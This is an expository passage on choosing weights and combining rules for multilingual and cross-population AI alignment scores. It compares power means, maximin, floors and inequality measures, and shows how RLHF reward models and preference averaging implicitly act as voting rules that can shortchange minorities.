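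In practice, the effect can be small. In the 2012 working version of the paper, Koriyama and colleagues calculated the best distribution of the European Parliament's 751 seats for two degrees of diminishing returns. Germany would get 109 or 97 seats, and Malta would get less than one in both cases. The actual allocation gave Germany 96 and Malta 6. Between these two countries, the best weights correspond to a τ of roughly 0.9. The argument therefore supports degressive proportionality but not a minimum of six seats.

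The case for degressive weights also depends on countries not voting in the same blocs each time. Koriyama and colleagues note that if several countries always vote together, they act like one large country, and the best weights need not be degressive. In their model, Malta gets its way 50 percent of the time even with almost no influence, because the others agree with it on half of the issues. A country that everyone else consistently opposes would get its way far less often.

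Real small states don't seem to be in that position in the EU. Müller (2026) reports in *Expanding EU majority voting is in the interest of small member states* that Hungary lost most often in public Council votes in 2025/26, and that the large states Spain and Germany were also among the most frequent losers. But governments usually hold a vote only once they have a majority, and some then vote no for symbolic reasons, so the results reveal little about who had to give way in the earlier negotiations. They also don't show what happens to minorities within a state, whom no distribution of votes among governments can protect.

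### What carries over to an average of scores

The square-root argument doesn't automatically carry over. Square-root weights compensate for the information lost when a representative reduces a divided country's views to a single yes or no. In the example with 1, 1 and 3 inhabitants, suppose the large country's representative can report how many people are on each side, and the assembly multiplies the margin between them by the country's weight. The expected total benefit then changes as follows.

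| What the large country reports | Weights 1, 1, 3 | Weights 1, 1, 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the majority's choice | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| How many people are on each side | 1.875 | 1.75 |

With the full numbers, proportional weights give the best possible result, the same as a direct vote of all five people. The weights that were best for yes-or-no votes now do worse because they correct for a loss that no longer occurs.

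An alignment score resembles the full report because a population's score of 0.62 enters the mean as 0.62 rather than being rounded up to 1. Sampling still loses some information, but the amount depends on how many people are interviewed, not how many live there, so it doesn't justify weighting by the square root of population either. If the scoring method discards the margins, for instance by counting the populations in which model X beats model Y, Barberà and Jackson's reasoning applies again. It leads to square roots, though, only if people within a population form their preferences largely independently.

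Kurz and colleagues' 2015 paper derives square-root weights for decisions on a continuous scale, such as a tax rate, but the result doesn't apply to a weighted mean. In their model, each country is represented by its median voter's position, and the assembly adopts the weighted median of these positions. If all voters are independent, large countries' medians tend to lie closer to the centre, so those countries are decisive more often and can have less weight per person. In a weighted mean, no country is decisive in this sense, because every population affects the result each time in proportion to its weight. Even for medians, Kurz and colleagues found that plain proportionality is best once people in the same country share some of their opinions.

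"One person, one vote" also applies to alignment scores, and more simply than it does to voting. If a population's score is the average of its members' scores, raising one member's score by 0.1 raises the global score by 0.1 times the population's weight, divided by its number of members. This effect is the same for everyone only if weights are proportional to population. Penrose needed an assumption about how people vote to equalise their influence, but averaging individual scores requires none. When researchers pool a population's answers before scoring them, one person's effect also depends on what the others answered, so weights proportional to population equalise influence only roughly.

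The argument from diminishing returns also applies to alignment scores, but it no longer favours small populations as such. In an assembly, size indicates how well a country is served, because large countries win more votes, whereas alignment scores show this directly. If the value of a score grows with its logarithm, a small gain for someone in E, where model X scores 0.30, is worth three times as much as the same gain for someone in A, where it scores 0.90. For model Y, a gain in D is worth slightly less per person than one in A, because Y already scores higher in D. A τ of 0.5 would give each member of D almost six times the weight of a member of A for either model. Koriyama and colleagues' argument therefore supports population weighting together with a combining rule that gives extra weight to low scores.

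The moral view that peoples have equal standing doesn't depend on how votes lose information, so it applies to scores as well as votes. Someone who holds it can reasonably choose equal weights for a fixed list of peoples. The political bargain that often comes with this view doesn't carry over to benchmarks. Small states can refuse to join a union unless they get extra votes, but nobody asks the populations in a benchmark whether they want to join. Someone torn between equal weight for persons and equal weight for peoples can choose a weighting in between, as long as they present it as a compromise and not as a mathematical result. *On influence and compromise in two-tier voting systems* (2018) makes a similar point about the EU, where allocating weights is "more than just a mathematical puzzle".

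None of these weightings protects a minority that loses every time. Suppose a developer chooses between two versions of a model twenty times, and populations A to D always do better with one version while E always does better with the other by the same margin. E loses all twenty choices whether it has 0.2 percent of the weight or the 20 percent that equal group weighting gives it. In Koriyama and colleagues' two-country example, the small country was better off because it won some of the disagreements. For E to win any, the rule that combines the scores would have to depend on how badly E is already doing.

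## Choosing between averages, the worst case and rules in between

Most proposed combining rules, from the plain mean to the minimum, belong to one family. A single number sets how strongly a rule in this family favours badly served populations, and evaluators can choose it independently of the weights.

### One formula from the mean to the minimum

With scores s₁ to sₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, the weighted power mean is

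global score = (w₁ × s₁^p + w₂ × s₂^p + … + wₙ × sₙ^p)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary weighted mean, and lower exponents give low scores more influence. With equal weights and p = −1, model Y's scores from the running example (0.70, 0.70, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.40) have reciprocals of 1.43, 1.43, 1.25, 1.25 and 2.50, which average 1.57. The global score is 1 / 1.57, or 0.636, compared with a plain mean of 0.680.

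The formula doesn't work at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches a weighted product:

global score = s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × … × sₙ^wₙ

Economists call this Nash welfare. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score, so ranking models by it becomes maximin. If two models have the same lowest score, leximin compares their second-lowest scores, then their third-lowest, and so on.

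Economists measure inequality aversion as 1 − p, following Anthony Atkinson. Model X scores three times as high in population A as in E, so if every person has the same weight, a small gain for a member of E counts 3^(1−p) times as much as the same gain for a member of A. The logarithm in the earlier argument from diminishing returns corresponds to p = 0, which gives a factor of 3, while p = −2 gives a factor of 27.

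The next table shows the global scores of X and Y for several exponents. Model Z scores 0.60 in every population, so its global score is always 0.600.

| p | X, equal weights | Y, equal weights | Winner | X, population weights | Y, population weights | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.620 | 0.680 | Y | 0.838 | 0.709 | X |
| 0 | 0.579 | 0.660 | Y | 0.830 | 0.708 | X |
| −2 | 0.492 | 0.610 | Y | 0.810 | 0.707 | X |
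| −3 | 0.455 | 0.582 | Z | 0.794 | 0.706 | X |
| −7 | 0.376 | 0.500 | Z | 0.667 | 0.696 | Y |
| −15 | 0.334 | 0.445 | Z | 0.454 | 0.601 | Y |
| −16 | 0.332 | 0.442 | Z | 0.442 | 0.588 | Z |
| Minimum | 0.300 | 0.400 | Z | 0.300 | 0.400 | Z |

With equal weights, Z overtakes Y as p falls from −2 to −3. With population weights, this happens between −15 and −16, because E contains only one person in 500. The formula has to magnify the effect of E's low score roughly 500 times for so small a group to decide the result. Z's score in E is 1.5 times Y's, and 500 lies between 1.5^15 (438) and 1.5^16 (657).

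Caring a lot about inequality therefore doesn't settle whether a small minority affects the result. At p = −3, a gain for a member of E under model X is worth 81 times the same gain for a member of A. That seems like strong aversion to inequality, but X still wins by a wide margin with population weights.

Exponents of 0 or below also behave oddly when a score is near zero. If E's score under X fell from 0.30 to 0.001, the population-weighted product would only drop from 0.830 to 0.821. If E's score fell to exactly 0, the product would be 0, whatever the other 998 million people scored. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) gives this sensitivity to a single person as a reason for using the plain sum, but notes that the sum is the same whether everyone scores 0.5 or half score 1 and half score 0.

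### Harsanyi's average and Rawls's worst case

The economist John Harsanyi gave two arguments for adding up people's utilities. In one, an impartial observer has an equal chance of becoming each person in a society, and so prefers the society with the highest average utility. The other is a theorem from 1955. Suppose that each person's preferences between risky prospects, and society's, satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. Society must then rank prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities, and the weights are equal if it also treats everyone symmetrically. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) applies this theorem to training language models on human feedback, and Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) use it to justify weighted sums in alignment in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social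 Choice Structure of Alignment*.

The theorem doesn't show that anyone should average alignment scores, because its utilities measure which gambles a person would accept. Suppose people prefer a guaranteed score of 0.60 to a coin toss between 0.90 and 0.30. Both options have the same expected score, so an extra point must be worth less to them when their score is already high. If utility grows with the logarithm of the score, adding up utilities ranks models in the same order as multiplying scores. Someone who accepts Harsanyi's theorem can therefore consistently choose either p = 0 or p = 1.

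In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls also imagined people choosing without knowing who they would be. He argued that because they had so much at stake and could not calculate their odds of ending up in each position, they would make the worst position as good as possible. Harsanyi replied that someone who always planned for the worst case could never cross a street, and that the people choosing should instead treat every position as equally likely.

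Rawls was writing about a society's basic institutions, which shape people's whole lives and are hard to leave. His argument therefore applies more strongly to an AI system that a government builds into all its services than to a chatbot with a dozen competitors.

Maximin can also be derived without Rawls. In *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, Choudhury and Deshpande (2021) suppose that nobody knows the right weights and look for the model that scores best under the weights least favourable to it. Those weights put everything on the model's worst language, so the best model is the one with the highest minimum score.

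This argument holds only if every possible weighting is allowed, including one that gives E all the weight. If people agree that the exponent τ on population size should lie between 0 and 1 and disagree only about its value, the lowest mean is 0.620 for X, 0.680 for Y and 0.600 for Z, so Y ranks first. Choudhury and Deshpande accept that in practice one can use knowledge of the field to restrict the weights. Restricting them generally gives a rule other than maximin.

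### What four axioms settle

Welfare economists also compare rules by the conditions they satisfy. Sakamoto (2025), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, defines four common ones for individuals:

- Pareto: a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off is an improvement. The weak version only covers changes that make everyone better off.
- Anonymity: if people swap scores, the result stays the same.
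- Pigou-Dalton transfer: moving a fixed amount from a better-off person to a worse-off one, so that the gap between them narrows, doesn't make things worse.
- Replication invariance: copying the whole population any number of times doesn't change which of two outcomes is better.

Anonymity determines the weights once someone has decided whether people or populations can swap scores without changing the mean. If any two people can swap, each person must have the same weight, so each population's weight is its share of all people. If any two populations can swap, each population must have the same weight. When model X's scores in A and E are swapped, the mean with equal group weighting stays at 0.620, but the mean with population weighting falls from 0.838 to 0.479 because the score for 600 million people drops from 0.90 to 0.30.

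A mean can satisfy both versions only when all populations are equally large, whereas the minimum can satisfy them whatever the population sizes because it doesn't depend on the weights. This makes maximin attractive to people who can't agree on weights, although they then have to accept its other consequences.

Choudhury and Deshpande explicitly choose the group version. They treat each language as an entity with its own claim, rather than as a group of speakers, partly because standard tests of grammar or inference don't measure how useful a system is to its users. They hadn't come across any work that weighted the average over languages, and presumed that researchers find such weights hard to determine and justify.

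The transfer condition also depends on whether the transfer is between groups or between persons. A transfer between groups takes 0.1 from A's score and adds 0.1 to E's. A transfer between persons could take 0.001 from each of A's 600 million members and add 0.3 for each of E's 2 million. X's score would then fall from 0.90 to 0.899 in A and rise from 0.30 to 0.60 in E. The population-weighted mean would stay at 0.838, but every power mean with p below 1 would rise. Sakamoto's version of the condition allows the overall score to stay the same after such a transfer, so the plain mean satisfies it. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018) requires the overall score to rise, which rules out the plain mean.

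*An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) shows that only power means meet a longer list of conditions. These include continuity and a requirement that populations with the same score under both models don't affect which model ranks higher. The transfer condition limits p to 1 or less. The conditions don't determine the weights, because Cousins lets people or groups swap scores only if they swap weights too. He suggests weighting by population size, so that splitting a group into parts with equal scores doesn't change the result.

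Cousins overstates the case by calling the power mean "effectively the only reasonable family". The requirement about populations with equal scores excludes any rule that depends on a population's rank among the others, and someone who thinks that being left behind is bad in itself may want such a rule. The conditions also assume that a score of 0 means the same for every population.

Choudhury and Deshpande use a much stronger condition than Pigou-Dalton transfer. Their "least difference principle" favours any narrowing of the gap between two languages, however much the better-off one loses, so scores of 0.31 and 0.32 are preferable to 0.30 and 0.90. They also require the ranking of models to stay the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of all scores. Together with Pareto and anonymity, these conditions lead to maximin, but most of that result already follows from the least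 difference principle.

### One large loss against many small gains

The case for going beyond a mean is clearest when many people gain a little and one person loses a lot. Sakamoto cites an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Equipment in a television station has fallen on a man called Jones, who is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many people are watching.

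A power mean with a finite exponent can't reproduce this judgement. Suppose everyone has the same weight, one person's score falls from 0.60 to 0.30, and other people's scores rise from 0.90 to 0.91. The table shows how many people must gain this much to make up for the loss.

| p | People who must gain 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30 |
| 0 | 63 |
| −2 | 309 |
| −5 | about 4,400 |
| Minimum | No number is enough |

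In 2010, Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden proved that no rule satisfying weak Pareto, Pigou-Dalton transfer and replication invariance can meet two demands that seem natural. The first is that small gains to others should never outweigh a badly off person's loss. The second is that large gains to most people should outweigh one person's small loss.

Replication invariance causes much of the trouble. Suppose that under some rule, raising one badly off person by 0.1 justifies a loss of 0.001 for each well-off person, however many there are. In a population made of 300 copies of the original, with 300 badly off people, the rule allows us to raise them one after another, and every well-off person loses 0.001 each time. Each badly off person ends up gaining 0.1 and each well-off person ends up losing 0.3. Under replication invariance, the same verdict must hold in the original population, so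 one person's gain of 0.1 now justifies a loss of 0.3 for each well-off person. Sakamoto proves that if the protection applies at every level of welfare, the only rule that also satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto and replication invariance is leximin.

One option between the average and the worst case is to weight people by rank, so that each counts slightly less than the next worse-off person. Sakamoto shows that this gives very bad results in large populations. If each step up in rank reduces a person's weight by about 1 percent, everyone after the worst-off thousand or so hardly counts. In his example, the rule ranks a million people with a welfare of 100 each above a million in which one person has 90, 999 have 100 and the remaining 999,000 have 300.

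Sakamoto therefore gives up replication invariance and combines the average with the total shortfall below a threshold. A version for the running example takes the population-weighted mean and subtracts c times the sum of all populations' shortfalls below 0.50. Only E is below this threshold, by 0.20 under X and 0.10 under Y. At c = 1, X scores 0.638, Y 0.609 and Z 0.600. At c = 1.5, Z scores highest at 0.600, followed by Y at 0.559 and X at 0.538.

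E now matters despite its small population, because the rule adds up shortfalls without dividing by anything. But splitting E into three provinces would triple its penalty, and X would fall to 0.238 at c = 1. This rule therefore needs a fixed list of populations even more than equal group weighting does.

### Maximin on published benchmarks

Choudhury and Deshpande applied maximin to published results for long-obsolete multilingual models from 2018 to 2020. They used nine tasks from each of two collections of tests, XGLUE and XTREME. On 13 of the 18 tasks, the model with the highest average score across languages also had the highest minimum. On three XTREME tasks, Facebook's XLM-R had the highest average, while Google's MMTE had the highest minimum.

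| Task | XLM-R, average | XLM-R, lowest | MMTE, average | MMTE, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 72.6 | 15.9 | 72.3 | 43.1 |
| Answering questions (TyDiQA) | 65.1 | 31.9 | 58.1 | 49.9 |
| Finding names in a text | 65.4 | 1.3 | 58.3 | 3.9 |

For tagging parts of speech, maximin looks clearly right, since it raises the lowest score by 27 points and lowers the average by only 0.3. Question answering involves a real trade-off. For finding names, maximin lowers the average by 7 points and raises the worst-served language's score from 1.3 to 3.9, but both scores are too low to be useful.

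A population that no system serves well can therefore decide the ranking. Choudhury and Deshpande recommend examining unusually high or low scores before applying any rule, and including or excluding those languages on practical grounds such as the reliability of the test. These grounds should be unrelated to the score, because dropping languages on which every model does badly would remove the populations that maximin is supposed to protect. If the low scores come from a population's internal disagreement, dividing by the best attainable score is a better remedy.

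The lowest of many scores is also likely to be one that came out too low by chance, especially if it comes from a small sample. On one XGLUE task, ranking web pages, maximin puts the model mBERT ahead of Unicoder because mBERT's lowest score is 64.5 and Unicoder's is 64.4. A developer can require a minimum sample size or treat scores this close as tied. Averages are less affected because chance errors partly cancel out.

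The most serious objection to maximin is that it ignores everyone except the worst-off group. Suppose one model scores 0.60 everywhere, and another scores 0.59 in population E and 0.99 in the other four. Maximin picks the first model, and so does leximin, which differs from maximin only when the lowest scores tie. Unlike maximin, leximin satisfies strong Pareto. Under maximin, lowering all of model Y's scores to 0.40 would make no difference.

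Defenders of maximin can reply that some things, such as not being insulted or misinformed, are owed to everyone before anyone gets more. That justifies giving the worst-off population priority up to some decent level, but not over a difference of 0.01 between two acceptable scores. A strongly negative exponent keeps so small a difference from deciding the ranking. With equal weights and p = −16, the model with 0.99 in four populations scores 0.65 and beats the one with 0.60 everywhere, although the same exponent ranks Z above X and Y.

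Maximin can change which languages developers invest in as well as which model they choose. Researchers had compared languages for a multilingual model's task-specific training and found that Spanish, Greek and Turkish gave the best average results. Choudhury and Deshpande calculated that under maximin the best choice would instead be Swahili, the language in which the model usually scored lowest when trained in another.

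Sometimes the choice of rule hardly matters. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests language models in simple two-player games, found that the sum, the product and the minimum largely agreed on the best outcome, and reported only the sum. The rules may agree less when a population includes a minority as small as one in 500, which a two-player game can't represent.

### Setting a floor for every population

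Another intermediate rule sets a minimum score for every population, then maximises the mean among the models that meet it. In the running example, a minimum of 0.40 excludes X, and Y then ranks first under either population weighting or equal group weighting. A minimum of 0.50 leaves only Z. Wojtowicz and colleagues derive rules of this kind for alignment, in which a developer maximises total welfare subject to limits on the harm to any person or group. Setting the strictest achievable limit gives maximin.

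*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) constructs a case in which choosing the higher mean neglects one group. A developer can ask only one more question about people's preferences. Asking group 1 gives the two groups utilities of 1 and δ/2, where δ can be as small as we like, and asking group 2 gives them δ and 1. If the groups are the same size, asking group 2 raises the mean by only δ/4 compared with asking group 1, and it leaves group 1 with almost nothing.

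A floor of 1 for group 1 would prevent this but leave group 2 with almost nothing. The example depends on allowing different floors for the two groups, since neither option would pass a common floor above δ. Floors are most useful when somebody can say what an acceptable score is and at least one system reaches it. They also treat nearly equal scores differently, since with a floor of 0.40, a model at 0.40 passes and one at 0.399 fails.

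### Measuring inequality separately

Instead of building inequality aversion into the global score, researchers can publish a measure of inequality beside the mean. Common measures are the gap between the highest and lowest score, the lowest divided by the highest, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) and the Gini coefficient. The Gini coefficient is the average difference between two randomly drawn scores, divided by twice the mean. With every population counted once, the running example gives these values:

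| Measure | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest minus lowest | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Lowest divided by highest | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0 |

Khanuja and colleagues chose the Gini coefficient for their study of Indian languages. They objected that the range and the standard deviation depend on the scale and react strongly to outliers. They value the Gini coefficient partly because it improves when a strong language loses and a weak one gains, and stays the same when all scores change in proportion. Halving every score would therefore leave it unchanged, so it can't measure quality. They count every language equally in the Gini coefficient but weight their mean by speakers, so the two measures use different versions of anonymity.

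A model that scores 0.10 everywhere has the same perfect values as Z on all four measures, so none of them is enough on its own to rank models. Multiplying the mean by 1 minus the Gini coefficient gives a usable score, which is 0.500 for X, 0.608 for Y and 0.600 for Z. With five populations, this is the same as weighting the scores, from lowest to highest, by 9/25, 7/25, 5/25, 3/25 and 1/25. Every weight is positive, so raising any population's score raises the result.

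### A composite that rewards uniformly poor models

Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy and inequality across 59 countries in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*. They told nine open models to answer 160 World Values Survey questions as members of particular groups, such as people aged 18 to 24 with a certain income in Ethiopia. They scored the models' answer probabilities against the real answers of 2,420 such groups, using 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and averaged the scores by country. All nine models date from 2023 or 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

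Mean accuracy ranged from 0.538 to 0.739. The most accurate model, GLM-4-9B, was not the most equal one. Jian and colleagues combined accuracy and inequality in a composite, for which lower values are better:

composite = √(mean divergence × coefficient of variation)

The last column of the next table follows from the gap and the ratio between the best and worst country, which they also report.

| Model | Mean accuracy | Coefficient of variation | Composite | Lowest country score |
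|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 0.739 | 0.0486 | 0.113 | 0.66 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 0.675 | 0.0286 | 0.096 | 0.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.627 | 0.0363 | 0.116 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.602 | 0.0546 | 0.147 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.538 | 0.0526 | 0.156 | 0.48 |

The composite ranks ChatGLM3-6B first, although GLM-4-9B has both the highest mean and the highest worst-country score of all nine models. GLM-4-9B's scores vary more than ChatGLM3-6B's because it does especially well in some countries. Multiplying the mean by 1 minus the Gini coefficient would put GLM-4-9B first, by 0.72 to 0.66.

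The composite can also get worse when one country's score rises and no other country's falls, which violates the Pareto principle. A model that scores the same in all 59 countries, whether 0.60 or 0.10, has a coefficient of variation of 0 and therefore a composite of 0, the best possible value. If the 0.60 model's score rises to 0.90 in a single country, its composite rises to 0.159, which is worse than the 0.156 of Qwen2.5-3B, the least accurate model in the table.

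Jian and colleagues say that multiplying divergence by variation penalises models that are strong on only one of the two. A product does this for desirable quantities, because a low value of either pulls the result down. But divergence and variation are both undesirable, so a very low value of either makes the result look good even when the other is high. Cousins proves a related result, that favouring the worst-off when combining harms across groups requires a power-mean exponent of at least 1, while a product corresponds to an exponent of 0.

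They do report accuracy and inequality separately and call the composite supplementary, because a uniformly poor model could appear equal. Readers who look at all the columns won't be misled. But the model with the best composite also changed in a second test, which used questions from the International Social Survey Programme and covered 20 countries, more than half of them European. In that test, GLM-4-9B had both the best composite and the highest accuracy.

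The same caution applies when developers use such measures to judge improvements. Jian and colleagues prompted eight models in Chinese, Arabic or Spanish for countries where people speak those languages. For four of them, the gains were concentrated in certain language groups, and the composite got worse even where mean accuracy rose. To find out whether this harmed anyone, developers have to check whether any country's own score fell.

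Giving the models more information raised mean accuracy and reduced variation between countries. When GLM-4-9B also received the same group's answers to three related questions, its mean accuracy rose from 0.739 to 0.768 and its coefficient of variation fell from 0.0486 to 0.0255. The published gap and ratio imply that the lowest country score rose from about 0.66 to 0.71, while the highest stayed at about 0.80. The version with more information has both a higher mean and a higher minimum, so a developer could adopt it without first deciding between Harsanyi and Rawls.

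## Aggregating votes and preferences instead of scores

The combining rules so far need a score for every population, but developers often know only which of two responses people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, people compare two responses to the same prompt. Developers fit a reward model to predict these choices by giving each response a number, its reward, and then train the language model to produce responses with high rewards. When people disagree, fitting the reward model amounts to holding an election among responses, though often nobody has deliberately chosen the voting rule.

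The voters are whoever labels the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that pooled labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors don't represent society's preferences. People who label more pairs get more weight, as with leaderboard votes.

### Arrow's theorem and the criteria that conflict

Social choice rules turn many people's rankings or votes into one collective result. Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951 is about rules that produce a complete and consistent ranking from any combination of individual rankings. With three or more alternatives, no such rule meets all of these conditions:

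- Unanimity: if everyone ranks a above b, the collective ranking does too.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of a and b depends only on how each person orders those two.
- No dictator: there is no single person whose preferences always prevail.

Majority voting on each pair, for instance, meets all three conditions but doesn't always produce a ranking. If a third of people rank a, b, c, a third rank b, c, a and a third rank c, a, b, then two thirds prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a.

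Two more criteria matter for alignment. The majority criterion used here requires that a response win if it beats every other response in a head-to-head vote. Proportionality requires a model to give each group's favourite response about as often as the group's share of the population. If 60 percent of people prefer response *a* and 40 percent prefer response *b*, the majority criterion requires the model to always give *a*, while proportionality requires it to give *b* about 40 percent of the time.

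It is debatable how far Arrow's theorem applies to RLHF. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) notes that the theorem concerns rankings of separate alternatives, while RLHF optimises continuous rewards, but still concludes that no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, call such results "suggestive but not directly dispositive". But we can check directly which of Arrow's conditions the usual reward model violates.

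### Why the Bradley-Terry model ranks responses like the Borda count

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring response y to response z depends on the difference between their rewards r:

probability of preferring y to z = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

When two options have equal rewards, each has a 50 percent probability of being chosen, and an option whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73 percent probability. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

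The Borda count is an 18th-century voting rule that gives each option one point for every option a voter ranks below it. A response's Borda score is equivalent to how often people prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the Bradley-Terry model ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count, given ample data and if each response can have any reward.

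In the proof, we change one response's reward slightly. This changes the fit in proportion to the gap between the response's predicted and actual win rates, averaged over its opponents. At the best fit, this gap is zero, so each response's average predicted win rate equals its Borda score. In the model, a response with a higher reward has a higher predicted win rate against any given opponent, so the response with the higher Borda score must have the higher reward.

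Suppose 60 percent of people rank three responses a, b, c and 40 percent rank them b, c, a. Fitting the model to these preferences gives rewards of 1.24 for a, 1.55 for b and 0 for c.

| Comparison | People who prefer the first response | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 60% | 42% |
| a against c | 60% | 78% |
| b against c | 100% | 82% |

In both columns, a wins 60 percent of its comparisons on average, b wins 70 percent and c wins 20 percent. Borda therefore chooses b, although most people prefer a to b. If we remove c, Borda chooses a by 60 to 40. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, because nobody has changed their mind about a and b. Borda's defenders can reply that b is the better compromise, since nobody ranks it last.

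Training can magnify the small gap between a and b. In standard RLHF, a response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(β × reward), where a larger β means stronger optimisation. If the model starts by giving each response a third of the time, β = 1 raises b to 51 percent and a to 38 percent. At β = 10, b rises to about 95 percent.

The rule also depends on how developers prepare the data. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects keep only the majority's choice for each pair. Responses then rank by how many head-to-head votes they win. This is the Copeland rule, and it would select a. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that RLHF respects pairwise majorities if a single person labels each pair. But that person's choice then counts as the majority, even though they may disagree with most of the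 population.

### Paraphrases that change the winner

In the example, both groups rank c directly below b, so c could be a clumsier paraphrase of b. Adding c to the list makes b win, much as splitting population A into provinces changed the winner under equal group weighting. Language models produce many versions of the same answer, so the winner can depend on how many versions of each answer happen to be in the sample.

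Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours. It guarantees stable rewards only if small changes to a response have little effect on people's preferences. This condition fails when everyone likes a paraphrase less than the original. The remedy also requires someone to define similarity.

Real reward models calculate rewards from features of the responses, so they can't adjust each reward separately. Because the same parameters have to fit all the comparisons at once, Halpern and colleagues prove, such a model can even violate unanimity by ranking one response above another that everyone prefers.

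### What comparisons leave out

Comparisons don't show how strong people's preferences are. Suppose response y is worth 2 to everyone, while response z is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Their means are equal, but both the product and the minimum favour y. If each person makes one comparison, half choose y and half choose z, just as they would if everyone were indifferent and picked at random. Asking more people wouldn't help, but Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that two comparisons per person can be enough under further assumptions.

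Researchers measure the resulting loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any model could achieve to the average utility the trained model achieves. According to Halpern and colleagues, the distortion of fully optimised Bradley-Terry training grows at least in proportion to η, a measure of how reliably people choose the response they like better. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback limits distortion to about η/2, and no rule that uses the same data can achieve lower distortion.

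Nash learning looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat in a majority of comparisons, without using a reward model. When the three groups' preferences form a cycle, it gives each response a third of the time. In the example with the 60 and 40 percent groups, it always gives response a. This meets the majority criterion, but the 40 percent never get their favourite.

### Averaging 1.3 million people's preferences

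Another approach is to fit a separate model for each person and then average the models. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) did this with data from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. It used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 per person.

Noothigattu and colleagues described each outcome with 23 numbers, such as how many elderly men would die and whether the victims were crossing legally. For each person, they estimated a preference vector with one weight per number. A person's score for an outcome is the sum of each number multiplied by its weight. They then averaged all the vectors so that a car could quickly pick the outcome with the highest score.

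An outcome's score doesn't depend on which other outcomes are available, so removing one never changes the order of the rest. Borda, Copeland and many other common rules also provably pick the same winner when applied to the averaged model. They agree because averaging has already settled the disagreements between people, so the choice of rule still matters. In 3,000 test cases, the averaged model picked the same outcome as a Borda count over the individual models 98.2 percent of the time with two outcomes and 95.1 percent with ten. The averaged model therefore approximates Borda well, but that doesn't make it fair to minorities.

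The averaging also weights people and countries implicitly. Each visitor's vector counts once, so a country's influence depends on how many of its people visited the website. And because the method assumes everyone's choices are equally noisy, someone who chooses more consistently gets a longer vector and has more influence on the average.

### How averaging shortchanges a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined what averaging does to a minority. They assume two groups whose members all agree among themselves, and give every preference vector the same length. The angle between the two vectors measures how much the groups disagree. At 0 degrees they agree on every comparison, at 90 degrees on half and at 180 degrees on none. If the differences between outcomes are equally likely to point in any direction, then

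minority's share of disputes won = angle between average and majority / angle between minority and majority

For a minority of 30 percent, the average is 0.7 times the majority's vector plus 0.3 times the minority's. When the two vectors are 90 degrees apart, the average lies 23.2 degrees from the majority's, so the minority wins 23.2 / 90, or 26 percent, of disputes. When they are 150 degrees apart, the minority wins 18.8 / 150, or 12.5 percent. The last two columns of the table show how often the averaged model agrees with each group over all comparisons. This agreement rate can serve as an alignment score.

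| Angle between groups | Comparisons in dispute | Disputes the minority wins | Majority's score | Minority's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 29.6% | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| 120° | 67% | 21.1% | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% | 0.90 | 0.27 |

A minority that mostly agrees with the majority gets nearly its proportional share, while one that disagrees on most questions gets much less. Population weights don't prevent this, since both groups' vectors are already weighted in proportion to their size.

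The minority does even worse if people misreport their preferences to pull the average towards their own. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always counter whatever the minority reports and bring the average back to its own true preferences. If the two groups settle into an equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. With a minority share of α, such an equilibrium exists exactly when

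angle between groups < 180° − arcsin(α / (1 − α))

For a 30 percent minority, the limit is about 154.6 degrees, so the minority's shares of 26 and 12.5 percent would both fall to zero. In equilibrium, the minority reports a vector at right angles to the majority's true preferences, and the majority exaggerates by 25.4 degrees in the opposite direction. Beyond 154.6 degrees, no stable pair of reports exists.

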